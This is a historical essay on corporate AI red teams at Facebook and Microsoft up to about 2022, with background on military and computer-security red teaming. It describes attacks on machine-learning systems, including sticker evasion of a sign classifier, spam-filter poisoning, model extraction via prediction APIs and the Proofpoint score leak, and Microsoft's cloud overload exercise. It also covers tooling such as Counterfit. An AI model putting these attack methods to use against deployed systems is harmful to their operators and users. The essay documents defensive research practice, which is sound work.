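# Industry AI red teams before ChatGPT: how they began, who staffed them, and how their work changed

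## What red teams were, and why AI seemed to need its own

A red team is a group that an organisation assigns to act as its adversary and find its weaknesses before a real enemy does. Armies used red teams first, in war games and exercises. Computer security specialists later adopted the practice, and by the 2010s some large technology firms employed full-time red teams to break into their own networks. An AI red team is a standing group that tests AI systems for failures. These teams looked mainly for security failures at first, and later for harmful behaviour too. Facebook and Microsoft started theirs from about 2018 onwards, several years before the public had chatbots like ChatGPT.

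Companies often call their AI red teams interdisciplinary. Checking that claim requires knowing whom they hired, from which fields, and in which year. It helps to know first who served on red teams before they were used for AI.

### From war games to computers

Sources give different but compatible explanations for why the colour is red. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024), by four Microsoft researchers including Gillespie and Shaw, traces it to the Cold War, when US forces assigned some of their own people to play the enemy, the Soviet Union.

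*The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a review by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, is a more useful source on how the military teams worked. One of its examples is a Navy programme, begun in the early 1970s, that looked for ways the Soviet Union might threaten American missile submarines. The Board attributed the programme's long life to the team's access to details of the submarines, its freedom to criticise, and its reporting to a senior official who was outside the submarine programme but could order changes. The Board also listed five typical causes of failure: a red team might take its assignment lightly, lose its independence to the bureaucracy, be too far removed from decisions to influence them, have too little contact with the people whose work it was challenging, or leak its findings and lose the decision-makers'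 confidence.

The Board's definition of a red team already allowed members to be chosen for subject expertise, a professional or cultural perspective, imagination, or a "penchant for critical analysis". But members of the missile-defence red teams that the Board examined usually had a strong technical background. One long-running team deliberately left out specialists in missile countermeasures, because the Pentagon worried that it was overlooking simple tricks. Its members, about half a dozen young officers and civil servants at a time, still had recent engineering degrees, but they had no classified information about the American system. They designed and often built devices to defeat it, and some of those devices worked in flight tests. The Board could not tell whether their work had changed the programme much.

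Early red teams in computing were called "tiger teams". Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, described serving on an Air Force team that logged in as an ordinary user with limited access and tried to reach everything else. The team found serious weaknesses every time, within hours or days. On one IBM machine that held sensitive procurement data, the team asked for the password file by name and the computer printed it.

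The team's best-known target was Multics, an operating system that its maker, Honeywell, promoted as secure. One flaw let a user alter a request after Multics had checked the user's permission but before it carried the request out. The team also planted a trap door, a few hidden instructions that bypass the security checks, in Honeywell's master copy. Honeywell then unknowingly shipped a trap door to a computer in the Pentagon, as Karger and Schell (2002) recall in *Thirty Years Later*. The team had made it harmless, and it stayed hidden until an audit at General Motors found it about a year after the Air Force published its report. *Thirty Years Later* also explains that the Air Force ordered the attack because Honeywell thought Multics secure enough and had declined to work on better security, and the Air Force wanted evidence to the contrary. Red teams since then have often been used to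 produce demonstrations that a product's owner finds hard to dismiss.

*Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) reconstructs a larger demonstration from 1997, in which a red team from the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces. The team used off-the-shelf equipment and tools that anyone could find on the internet, and got far enough into Defense Department networks to degrade military command. The red team said the defenders were "on the run" by the third day. The Pentagon set up its first joint cyber command the following year.

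### How a security red team worked in the 2010s

Microsoft is a useful example because it later formed one of the first AI red teams. In November 2014, it announced a white paper on how it attacked its own cloud services. The announcement, *Red Teaming*, described the practice as already many years old. Microsoft's accounts are all partly advertising, but they describe the same specific procedure.

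The red team studied current threats, picked an adversary to imitate, and set a goal. Microsoft's *Red vs. Blue* profiles an Office 365 team whose goal could be domain administrator privileges, which amount to control of the whole network. The attackers could steal passwords or send deceptive emails to the engineers who ran the service, but they could not touch customer data or interrupt the service. Managers measured how long the attackers took to compromise the first machine and how long they took to gain full control. The defenders, the "blue team", got no warning and treated the intrusion as real until they worked out who was behind it. The two sides then met and, according to Microsoft's *Assurance monitoring and testing*, fully disclosed to each other what they had done and found in every breach, so that engineers could close the gaps.

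Some red teams did not rely on surprise. The red team at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, worked for hire for companies and agencies. It announced its attacks in advance and still got in. In the laboratory's *Keep telling yourself*, team members describe first asking executives about their "worst nightmares" to learn what most needed protection.

Red teaming is easy to confuse with penetration testing and bug bounties. In a penetration test, the testers look for ways into a particular system, and its defenders know they are coming. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws.

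Everyone in Microsoft's account is a security specialist or an engineer. Machine learning appears in it as a tool for defence. The head of the blue team used a statistical model of normal server activity to spot intruders, and nobody mentions attacking the model itself.

### Why a learned model fails differently

The Multics flaw was a programming mistake. The two steps had been written in a way that left a gap, and a programmer could rewrite them. A learned model has no such line to correct. Engineers show it thousands of labelled examples, and a procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels, so no person writes the resulting rule. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard report for policymakers, argues that attacks on such systems exploit limits of the learning method itself, and that the attacker may not need to hack anything. The contrast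 with ordinary software is less sharp than the report suggests, since Honeywell's repairs to Multics opened a new hole, but Honeywell's engineers could at least find the faulty instructions.

Researchers had sorted the attacks into a few kinds by 2018, and three matter most here.

**Evasion** means altering an input so that a model misjudges it. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their image classifier then read it as a speed-limit sign in 84.8% of the video frames they filmed from a moving car. (The Belfer Center turns this kind of attack into tape that makes a self-driving car see a green light. The experiment was against a sign classifier on its own, without the rest of a car's driving system.)

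**Data poisoning** means corrupting the data a model learns from so that it later behaves wrongly. A spam filter that learns from users' reports is an obvious target because spammers can open many accounts and report their own messages as "not spam".

**Model extraction** means copying a model's behaviour by querying it and training another model on the answers. Suppose a company sells access to a model that predicts whether a borrower will default. A rival submits thousands of invented borrowers, records the predictions, and trains a copy without paying for the original data. If the model is simple, the rival can copy it without training. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues pointed out in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) that a logistic regression returns a probability p for which ln(p/(1−p)) = w·x + b, where x is the input and w and b are the secret numbers. Each query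 therefore gives one linear equation. A model with n inputs has n + 1 unknowns, so n + 1 well-chosen queries recover it exactly.

This required statistics and some calculus, or in the spam case patience and a lot of accounts, but none of it required the skills of Microsoft's Office 365 attackers.

### Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay on Twitter, a chatbot that talked like a teenager and was meant to learn from its conversations. Within hours users had it posting racist and pro-Nazi messages, and Microsoft took it down in less than a day. Peter Lee, then the head of Microsoft's research division, apologised two days later in a blog post. He called the incident a "coordinated attack" that exploited a vulnerability, and admitted that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one.

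That is a security engineer's vocabulary, which explains why security staff kept returning to the case. Tay had an adversary, a weakness and a public failure, although nobody had broken into a server. When Microsoft and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, published a catalogue of attacks on machine learning in 2020, they filed Tay under poisoning. The label fits only loosely, because Tay made many of its worst posts when users told it to repeat after them, which requires no learning. Lee did not explain the mechanism in detail. The harm lay in what Tay said, and nobody stole data or lost service, so a red team judged by how quickly it gained domain administrator access would have had no reason to look for this kind of harm.

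### What the researchers knew by 2018, and what companies met

Spammers had been rewording messages for years to get past machine-learning filters, and computer scientists had studied the problem since at least 2004. Research grew quickly after 2013, when *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, showed that changes too small to see could make an image classifier give a wrong answer. The same altered image often fooled a second network trained on different data.

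Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy offered a simple explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). If a model scores an image by a weighted sum of its pixel values, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, an attacker can raise the score by shifting every value by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. No value changes by more than ε, but the score rises by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), which grows with the number of values, about 150,000 in a modest colour image. They argued that deep networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same method to work on them.

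Defences against attacks on models worked poorly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine that a leading conference had accepted for 2018 and found that seven relied on hiding the information an attacker would use. They defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly. A company that wanted to protect a model in 2018 therefore could not simply buy or copy a fix, which was a fair reason to employ someone who could at least measure the problem.

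It was unclear whether companies faced this problem in practice. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues complained that most papers assumed an attacker who must keep changes invisible, and that it was hard to find a real attacker under that restriction. For example, someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. The attacks reported by industry looked cruder than those in the papers. Spammers tried a form of data poisoning that required no mathematics. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in May 2018 that they had made at least four large-scale attempts over the previous winter to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting masses of spam as legitimate.

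The laboratory attacks could also work on commercial systems. In 2016 Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues attacked image classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google without knowing how they worked internally, and most of the altered images fooled the classifiers. But there was little public evidence that anyone outside a university was using such attacks.

### The people who were not in security

Three other groups of employees, all discussed later, already dealt with AI systems that misbehaved or with people who misbehaved on platforms.

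*Responsible AI* is corporate work on fairness, harmful content, privacy and accountability in AI products. It was still new in 2018. Google published its AI principles that June, and Microsoft had an internal committee on AI ethics. Most of the staff were researchers, including some social scientists. They wrote principles, advised on sensitive projects and studied bias in models. Most systematic fairness testing of products came later.

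*Trust and safety* departments, which write and enforce an online platform's rules on abusive content and conduct, were far bigger than red teams. Facebook had about 7,500 content reviewers in April 2018, when it first published the detailed guidelines they worked from. Reviewers knew from daily practice how users get around rules. Gillespie and colleagues note that the harms AI red teams came to test for closely resemble those moderators had long dealt with: hate speech, harassment, self-harm, child abuse and terrorism. Gillespie and colleagues add that platforms had first left such judgments to their own engineers, who often underestimated the harm to women and minorities.

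*Policy* staff, many of them lawyers or former officials, dealt with governments and regulation, and at some firms they also drafted the content rules. A few AI laboratories and universities employed a different kind of policy specialist, researchers who studied how people might misuse the technology. In February 2018 a group of these researchers and computer scientists (Brundage, Avin and colleagues) published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted AI developers to explore borrowing practices from computer security, including red teaming.

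## The first teams at Facebook and Microsoft, 2018 to 2020

By the end of 2019, Facebook and Microsoft both had an AI red team, or at least the beginnings of one. Facebook's team grew out of computer vision and content moderation, and worried mostly about people getting banned or deceptive material past automatic filters. Microsoft's team grew out of computer security and worried about hackers. There is little record of how either team began, and Microsoft staff have made contradictory statements about which company was first.

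### Facebook's filters and the people who evade them

Facebook used machine learning to search far more posts than its reviewers could read for hate speech, misinformation and other banned material. When a filter removes a post, the user has a reason to alter it and try again. This is a form of evasion, and it succeeds if the altered post gets past the filter and still conveys its message.

Facebook (2021) wrote in *Facebook's five pillars of Responsible AI* that the AI Red Team's purpose was to work with product teams to test how well the company's "integrity systems", its name for such filters, stood up to adversaries. The post does not include results from those tests, the team's founding date or any information about who proposed the team.

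The team's origins are clearer from the career of its leader, Cristian Canton Ferrer, a computer vision researcher. According to Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *Cristian Canton Ferrer*, he worked on visual effects for the film industry before working at Microsoft Research from 2012 to 2016. At Facebook he also ran the computer vision team in the Community Integrity division, which dealt with harmful content, misinformation and manipulated media. RSA Conference's *Cristian Canton*, a speaker biography, describes the red team's subject as weaknesses arising from the use or misuse of AI, "related to misinformation and election interference". Neither biography lists a job in computer security, and his experience was in building the kind of detector that the red team would attack.

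### Making deepfakes in bulk

The team's best-documented work was on deepfakes, videos in which a neural network has replaced one person's face with another's. In September 2019 Facebook announced the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public competition to write software that could detect them, with Microsoft among its partners. The red team made the examples that entrants needed to train their software. That October, *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset* (Dolhansky, Howes and colleagues, 2019) described a first batch of about 5,000 clips. Its five authors gave their affiliation as "AI Red Team, Facebook AI".

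Face-swapping of this kind takes machine-learning skill and a lot of computing power. In the method the team used most, a single network, the encoder, learns to compress pictures of two people into descriptions of features such as pose and lighting. A separate decoder for each person learns to redraw that person's face from these descriptions. Sending the first person's description through the second person's decoder produces the second person's face in the first person's pose. Each pair of people needs a new model, which took about a day to train on one graphics processor.

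The preview paper also proposed a way to score detectors, and here the authors' experience of moderation shows. Deepfakes are very rare among real uploads but made up most of the dataset, so a detector could score well on the dataset and still bury a platform in false alarms. The authors therefore defined a weighted precision:

wP = TP / (TP + α·FP)

TP is the number of fakes the detector flags, and FP is the number of genuine videos it flags. α is how many times more genuine videos per fake the platform has than the dataset. Suppose a detector flags 80 fakes and one genuine video. Its ordinary precision is 80/81, or 99%. With α = 100, its weighted precision is 80/180, or 44%. The researchers used 100 because the preview had so few genuine videos, but they thought the realistic value could be about 40 million.

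The most precise of their three baseline detectors was right for 93% of the videos it flagged, but it caught only 8% of the fakes. Its weighted precision works out at about 12%. They suggested using weighted precision to estimate the cost of having people check the flagged videos. Facebook's team was thinking about the workload of a moderation department, whereas Microsoft's Office 365 attackers had timed their break-ins.

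The full dataset followed in June 2020, and Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues described it in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020). The team had 3,426 paid actors filmed, though by the paper's count only 960 appear in the finished set. All the actors had agreed to let software manipulate their faces, which was unusual when many such datasets used videos taken from YouTube. Training a model for every possible pair in one group of 857 people would have taken almost 1,000 years of processor time, so the team instead matched people who looked alike and trained 6,683 models on more than 800 processors. It produced over 100,000 fake clips by eight methods, deliberately including some crude ones to represent forgers who make little effort.

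More than 2,000 people entered over 35,000 models in the competition. VentureBeat's *Facebook’s improved AI isn’t preventing harmful content from spreading* reported that the best model reached 82.56% accuracy on the public dataset. Dolhansky and colleagues still called deepfake detection an unsolved problem, although they found that a detector trained only on their clips could recognise real deepfakes from the internet.

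Little of this is red teaming in the strict sense. The team imitated forgers, but it supplied the forgeries to outside competitors and did not attack a Facebook product. Facebook published the least about the tests that do fit the definition, which were against its own filters.

### Fairness, and the people on the team

The team also worked on fairness. About 74% of the actors in the 2019 preview were women and 68% were white, and the preview paper promised a more varied group for the full release. In April 2021 members of the team published Casual Conversations, a collection of more than 45,000 videos for checking whether vision and audio models work equally well for people of different ages, genders and skin tones, and in different lighting. Three of its six authors, including Canton Ferrer, had also worked on the full deepfake dataset. By 2021, then, Facebook's red team was also working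 on harms that involve no attacker, such as a camera losing track of dark-skinned faces.

In its 2021 posts, Facebook described its Responsible AI team as interdisciplinary, but not its AI Red Team. The Responsible AI team was a separate group that housed most of the company's fairness work. Kloumann and Tannen (2021), in *Building AI That Works Better for Everyone*, called it "interdisciplinary". Three months later, Facebook called it "cross-disciplinary" in a post that described the AI Red Team without any such adjective.

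The names on record suggest that the distinction was fair. Besides Canton Ferrer, the 2019 paper lists Brian Dolhansky, Russ Howes, Ben Pflaum and Nicole Baram. Three more people appear in biographies:

- Caner Hazirbas, the first author of the Casual Conversations paper, was a research scientist with a doctorate from the Technical University of Munich. Facebook's *Caner Hazirbas* gives his interests as computer vision and adversarial machine learning, and places the red team in a department called Facebook AI Applied Research.
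- Joanna Bitton was a software engineer. InfoconDB's *Joanna Bitton* calls her an "original member" of the team. Her name is missing from the 2019 paper, so either its five authors were not the whole team or "original" is meant loosely.
- Stefan Hermanek was the product manager. He had worked at start-ups that sold AI products for sales and data analysis, according to RSA Conference's *Stefan Hermanek*.

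That makes eight people, and there may have been others. Of the four whose backgrounds are known, two were computer vision researchers, one was a software engineer and one was a product manager. Although the team shared a subject with trust and safety, none of the four biographies mentions social science, law or work as a content reviewer.

Bitton also wrote AugLy, a library of programs for altering images, sound, text and video, which Facebook released in June 2021. Her biography describes it as a way to "bypass classifiers and perform other attacks", while Facebook presented it as a way to train models to withstand such alterations. It serves both purposes, since a developer can find altered copies that get past a filter and then add them to the filter's training data.

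In May 2021 Hermanek led the first "AI Red Table", an online meeting where Facebook brought together AI red teamers from industry and universities to compare methods. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's team, recalls a running joke that everyone in the field would fit in a 14-foot catamaran (CSO Online, *AI red teaming comes of age*, 2026), so the guest list was probably short.

### Microsoft's start in security data science

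Siva Kumar, whom Microsoft called a "data cowboy", came to the subject from defensive computer security. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, where he is an affiliate, lists a Bloomberg profile of him from January 2019. The summary describes him as someone "who trains security algorithms", meaning models that watch for hackers' behaviour and adapt to it. Anyone who relies on such models to catch intruders has good reason to ask how the models themselves could be attacked.

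Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) write in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that Microsoft's AI team grew out of the company's existing red teams and at first looked mainly for traditional security flaws and ways to evade classical machine-learning models. Siva Kumar told CSO Online that in 2019 he would have described his job as imitating "nation-state adversaries". Conventional security red teams also imitate such adversaries, who are very different from a Facebook user reposting a blocked picture.

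His outside collaborators were more varied. In October 2018 he co-wrote a paper on how the law should respond to attacks on machine learning. A year later he helped write *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, a catalogue of ways that learned systems can fail, which Microsoft produced with the Berkman Klein Center. Its other authors included Kendra Albert of Harvard Law School. Lawyers were therefore involved with the subject at Microsoft as co-authors and advisers from about the time the team began, but there is no sign that the team employed any.

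### What 28 organisations told Microsoft

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, February 2020) gives the clearest statement of the problem that Microsoft thought it was solving. The paper, whose eight authors all worked at Microsoft, reported interviews with 28 organisations about how they protected their machine-learning systems. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, calls it the first work of its kind.

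The interviewees at each organisation were the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security. The two sometimes worked on the same team, and in some smaller organisations one person held both roles. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees. By sector, ten were cybersecurity companies, and most of the others were in healthcare, government, banking and consulting.

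All 28 said that the security of their AI systems mattered to their business. Few had done anything about it:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Do you secure your machine-learning systems today? | 3 yes, 22 no, 3 without a satisfactory answer |
| Do you have working knowledge of attacks on machine learning? | 5 of 28 |
| Are you ready to assign staff to the problem? | 6 of 28, all of them large organisations or government bodies |

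The paper's introduction gives the number of organisations that lacked the right tools to secure their systems as 25 of 28, but its findings give 22 of 25, leaving out three government organisations that did not answer satisfactorily. The introduction's figure may come from adding those three to the 22. The proportions are nearly the same (89% and 88%), but counting an unsatisfactory answer as a "no" is hard to defend, so 22 of 25 is the better figure to quote. Other errors also suggest haste, as the tables of organisation types and most-feared attacks both add up to 29 instead of 28, although each organisation could choose only one attack.

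The interviews help explain the inaction. One security analyst worried about deceptive emails and malware, and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Because large companies had released widely used machine-learning software such as Google's TensorFlow, many analysts assumed it had built-in protection against these attacks. Some organisations rented their models from a cloud provider and expected the provider to deal with such attacks.

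Ten organisations chose data poisoning as the attack that would hurt them most, and six chose model theft. Tay may have made poisoning famous, according to the paper, and one financial company mentioned Tay by name. Only two organisations chose adversarial examples, the altered inputs on which academics had spent most of their effort, and none chose the physical kind, such as stickers on a stop sign. None of the organisations in the sample made cars or drones.

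The sample is small, leaves out start-ups and comes mostly from the United States and Europe, which limits how far the results generalize. The researchers conceded that it leans heavily towards security-conscious fields, which if anything should have made the results look better than the average company's. They also asked only about malicious attacks, so the survey doesn't cover models that are unfair or that fail by accident. Microsoft had an interest in the results, since it sells both cloud AI and security products. However, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites a later study by Boenisch and colleagues in which 72 participants also showed low awareness of these threats.

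The most useful finding about who belongs on an AI red team is that the security staff interviewed mostly could not detect or respond to an attack on a model, and the developers interviewed with them did not know what to expect from one. Microsoft had faced a similar gap between security staff and developers before. After a worm spread through its web server software in 2001, the company stopped writing new software for two months and paired security experts with developers to fix known flaws. The resulting routine, the Security Development Lifecycle, became standard in the software industry, and the 2020 paper proposed extending it to machine learning.

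Red teaming was one of the proposed extensions. The authors reasoned that the risk of an attack depends on its likelihood and the damage it would do. A model's developers can estimate the damage, but somebody has to try the attack to judge its likelihood, and the authors gave that job to "an independent security team". Their plan therefore needed people from two professions, security and machine learning.

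### Which team came first

The same passage describes Facebook as the first in industry to start an AI red team, and calls the practice unexplored by others. This is an odd claim for Siva Kumar to have signed in February 2020 if he had been running such a team at Microsoft for up to two years. He also co-wrote the 2025 paper by Bullwinkel and colleagues, which states that Microsoft's team was officially established in 2018. A 2023 Microsoft post gives the same year and describes the team at that time as "a group of interdisciplinary experts".

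Journalists who interviewed Siva Kumar give a later year. CSO Online reports that he launched the team in 2019, though the year is in the reporter's words, not a quotation. Tech Brew's *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams* (2022) reports that Microsoft, Meta (formerly Facebook) and Google had all set up versions of AI red teams "since 2019".

There is little evidence for the claim that Facebook had the first AI red team. The 2020 paper cites only the deepfake preview of October 2019, which is about face-swapped videos and does not say when the team started or whether it was the first. The preview's only relevant detail is an author affiliation containing the words "AI Red Team". Microsoft was a partner in the deepfake competition, so its staff could easily have seen the preview and noticed the affiliation. The affiliation shows that Facebook's team existed by October 2019, but not whether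 other companies already had one.

The dates are easier to reconcile if they refer to different events. Foresight Institute's *Hyrum Anderson*, a biography of a machine-learning engineer who worked at Microsoft, says Anderson "organized" the company's AI Red Team and, as chair of the team's governing board, oversaw the first exercises on production AI systems, meaning systems already in use. The Org, a company staff directory and not a strong source, says he joined Microsoft in 2020. The 2020 survey paper thanks him as a Microsoft engineer, so he had probably arrived by the first weeks of that year. If both biographies are right, Microsoft's AI red team did not attack a live product before about the start of 2020. Bullwinkel and colleagues start their count of operations in 2021.

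Plausibly, people in Microsoft's security groups took up the problem in 2018, Siva Kumar had a recognisable team by 2019, and Anderson gave it a board and its first live targets from about 2020. In that case the 2020 paper could have left out Microsoft's own effort without being misleading, because that effort did not yet meet the paper's definition of red teaming. The word "officially" in the 2025 paper fits this account badly, and a founding document from 2018 would overturn it. Without one, the statement from 2020 deserves more weight than the dates Microsoft supplied three and five years later, when an early start had become worth advertising. Facebook's team was probably the first that outsiders could identify by name, and Microsoft's 2018 date probably marks the start of the work, before a team was attacking products.

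## Hackers and data scientists: Microsoft's team at work, 2020 to 2022

Hyrum Anderson joined Microsoft around the start of 2020, when its AI red team barely existed. "I was the red team," he recalled in *A Day in the Life of a Microsoft Principal Architect* (2021), an episode of Security Unlocked, a podcast in which Microsoft's security staff interviewed colleagues. Siva Kumar had championed an AI red team inside the company for several years, by Anderson's account, and recruited him to help lead it. By mid-2021 Anderson ran a group within Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, that both attacked machine-learning systems and built defences for them. The podcast was company publicity, but its guests were candid and gave more detail about who did what than Microsoft's official posts did.

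### Three careers

Anderson came to security from electrical engineering, in which he had a doctorate focused on signal processing and machine learning. He had worked at two government-funded laboratories before moving to security companies as a data scientist. He remembers a colleague at one of them, Mandiant, admitting that nobody quite knew what to do with him. His later research included training a program to disguise malicious software from machine-learning detectors. In 2021 he still described himself as a relative newcomer to security and said his teammates were teaching him all the time.

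Will Pearce, by contrast, came from offensive security. BSidesLV's *Will Pearce*, a 2019 conference biography, describes him as a consultant at Silent Break Security who ran red-team operations and mainly researched malware and Windows. He also taught courses in offensive hacking. He joined Microsoft in about the autumn of 2020 and led the red team inside Anderson's group. In June 2021, he said in Security Unlocked's *Red-teaming AI with CounterFit* that the team had "a couple of members" who were very experienced data scientists and machine-learning engineers. He had no formal training in their field, but he understood attacks and knew how to run an operation, while they understood the algorithms in depth.

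Amanda Minnich, who was on the team by 2022, had a doctorate in computer science. According to Black Hat's *Amanda Minnich*, she had used machine learning to classify malware at Sandia and Mandiant, then worked at Twitter on foreign election interference and spam campaigns. There she used graph clustering, which looks for groups of accounts with unusually close links. Of the three, she had the most experience with the abuse that trust and safety departments handle, though she had approached it as a computer scientist. Microsoft Ignite's *Amanda Minnich* also lists a bachelor's degree in biology, but nothing in her career suggests that Microsoft hired her for it.

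### The spam filter that leaked its scores

Pearce had combined the two fields before he joined Microsoft. In 2019 he and Nick Landers studied an email filter made by the security company Proofpoint. Pearce noticed that replies to messages he sent through the filter contained a numerical spam score in their headers, the technical lines that mail programs usually hide. Spotting the score didn't require machine learning, but it did take a hacker's habit of reading everything a system returns.

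The pair then sent the filter a large public collection of emails from Enron, the failed energy company, and recorded the score for each one. This required someone who could automate a mail system. They needed machine learning for the next step, which was to train their own model on the thousands of messages and scores so that it could predict a score from the text. This was a form of model extraction, although a rough copy was enough for their purpose.

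Pearce and Landers could now experiment on their copy of the filter for as long as they liked without sending Proofpoint anything. They worked out which words it treated as good or bad, and used them to write malicious emails that the real filter scored favourably. The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix's *Case Studies Page*, part of a catalogue that Microsoft helped to create, calls the two men "ML researchers", but Pearce's own account of his training suggests they were closer to hackers who had learned some machine learning.

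The US standards agency listed the flaw in a public register of software vulnerabilities in March 2020. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated it 3.7 out of 10 for severity. The company said the leaked score was an intermediate one that did not directly decide what to block, and that most customers also ran a newer filter that this method could not copy. It added that the attack relied on a customer's own mail server returning messages sent to non-existent addresses, which customers could prevent with a recommended setting. Proofpoint had an interest in playing the flaw down. But if it was right about the setting, the machine-learning part of the attack depended on an ordinary configuration mistake, which a data scientist working alone might easily have missed.

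### An attack on Microsoft's own cloud

In Security Unlocked's *Unpacking the New ML Threat Matrix* (2021), Siva Kumar described attacking a copy first and then the original, as Pearce and Landers had done, as a common pattern. Microsoft's best-documented exercise from this period used a similar method, but the team built its copy from files it found inside the company.

The target was a cloud system in which users requested virtual machines and a machine-learning model assigned each one to a server. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. Cloud companies often promise more capacity on a server than it has, because most customers use only part of what they request. Suppose ten customers have each requested eight processor cores on a server with 40. The server has enough while they use an average of four each, but if several suddenly use all eight,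 the others run short.

Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* reported the steps from a talk that Anderson gave in February 2021:

1. The team started with a valid login, on the assumption that a real attacker could get one by phishing (tricking an employee with a deceptive message) or from a reused password.
2. It found that any user could read the model's training data and key parts of the process that collected the data.
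3. It used these to build a rough copy of the model, and searched the copy for requests that would overload a server. Working on a copy mattered because the team did not know what monitoring protected the real service.
4. It logged in through another account, made those requests, and ran programs on the new machines that consumed large amounts of processor time and memory. This denied service to other users' software on the same server.

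The one difference in the catalogue's shorter account is that the team found the model file itself. In both versions, the attack depended on an ordinary login and on files that too many people could open. Anderson himself concluded in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (2021) that traditional measures such as access control were still the most important protection for machine-learning systems.

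In his podcast interview, Anderson described who did what in an exercise that he did not name but that is almost certainly this one. He worked with the Azure red team, the network hackers who already tested Microsoft's cloud, and told them what a machine-learning model would look like if they came across one. Two colleagues, whom he called Kathy and Susie, found one. He worked out how to break it, and they completed the operation. He called himself "a one trick pony" in an otherwise conventional red team.

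In a second exercise, the Azure red team tested a product for running AI on devices outside the data centre. The only traditional hacking step was finding out which model the product used. The team obtained a public version of the model and wrote a program that kept altering an image, in ways a person could not see, until the model misread it. The altered image then fooled the product as well.

At first, the team lent a data scientist to a group of hackers. By mid-2021, about a year and a half later, it had a hacker, Pearce, who could do much of the data scientist's work. Anderson described him as "an ops person who gets ML" and said he could now carry out a whole engagement himself.

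### How an operation ran

Pearce described two ways of starting. For an important service, or one not yet on the market, the team contacted the owners, agreed on rules of engagement and a schedule, and set up an official project. For a product already on sale, he often just looked through the Azure website, set the product up in the team's own account as any customer could, and attacked it there. Both ended in a report to the owners on what the team had done and what it recommended.

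Anderson said that the team asked product owners for their "nightmare" and then tried to make it happen, much as Sandia's red team had asked executives about theirs. The approach was partly meant to make product teams care about the results. Pearce complained that a conventional red team could show the damage immediately by taking over a network or copying a database of personal information, whereas making a model mistake a dog for a cat left product teams unmoved. One of his better examples was expense fraud, in which an employee changes a digit on a receipt to turn a $20 purchase into a $30 one and keeps the difference. Many such systems send a claim to a person if the model is less than 90% confident, so an attacker has to make the model accept the false figure with high confidence.

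By 2022 an AI Red Team Board of executives from different parts of Microsoft governed the team. Siva Kumar told Tech Brew that projects usually lasted six weeks to three months and that members divided the work by specialty. A security specialist might look for flaws in the open-source software around a model. An adversarial machine-learning researcher would test whether outsiders could steal the model, reconstruct its private training data or get it to reveal private information. Software developers and engineers then built tools to help Microsoft guard against common attacks. Microsoft would not say what share of its AI projects went through this testing or how it chose them, so the few cases it described are poor evidence of how thoroughly it tested its products.

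One February, probably in 2022, Minnich attacked a complex machine-learning system that a Microsoft partner operated. Her only information was one block of code. She tried to confuse the system with a single image and then with several. Finally she played it a sequence of images in a continuous loop, like a thief who feeds old footage to a security camera, and gained control. Replaying a recording is an old security trick that needs no mathematics, but judging that it might work on this system, after two other approaches had failed, is hard to learn from security or data science textbooks.

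### Counterfit

Pearce had to test models that handled text, images, sound and tables of numbers, but most of the available tools worked on only one or two of these. The tools were also libraries, collections of code for programmers to build on, whereas he was used to running attack programs by typing short commands. At first he wrote a separate script for each attack. The spam-filter research alone had left him with about 15 files and several services to connect.

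He therefore built Counterfit, which Microsoft released for free in May 2021. The name is a pun, because data scientists "fit" a model when they train it, and to "counterfit" a model is to steal it. Counterfit provided a common set of commands for running attack algorithms that researchers had already published, in particular those in two collections, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and TextAttack. In its announcement, Microsoft compared Counterfit's commands and terminology to those of Metasploit, a program that security testers already used to break into conventional systems.

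Most of these algorithms repeatedly send the model an input, read the answer and change the input slightly, keeping the changes that help. How quickly this succeeds depends on how much detail the answers contain. In *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Pearce and Severi (2021) ranked the kinds of answer for an audience of hackers. An answer of "cat" is useful, but "cat: 850, dog: 149" is much better, because the attacker can see whether each change moves the score towards "dog" long before the answer changes. Pearce and Severi also warned that saving an altered image as a JPEG can ruin hours of work, because the format compresses the file.

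Counterfit automated attacks on models for red teams, and companies could rerun the attacks at regular intervals to see whether a model was getting safer. It also recorded every input and output, which gave defenders examples of attacks. Pearce told an interviewer that it did not protect models from theft. The first release included only evasion attacks. In December 2021 Microsoft added methods for copying models and for inferring or reconstructing their training data, along with the alterations in AugLy, the Facebook red team's library.

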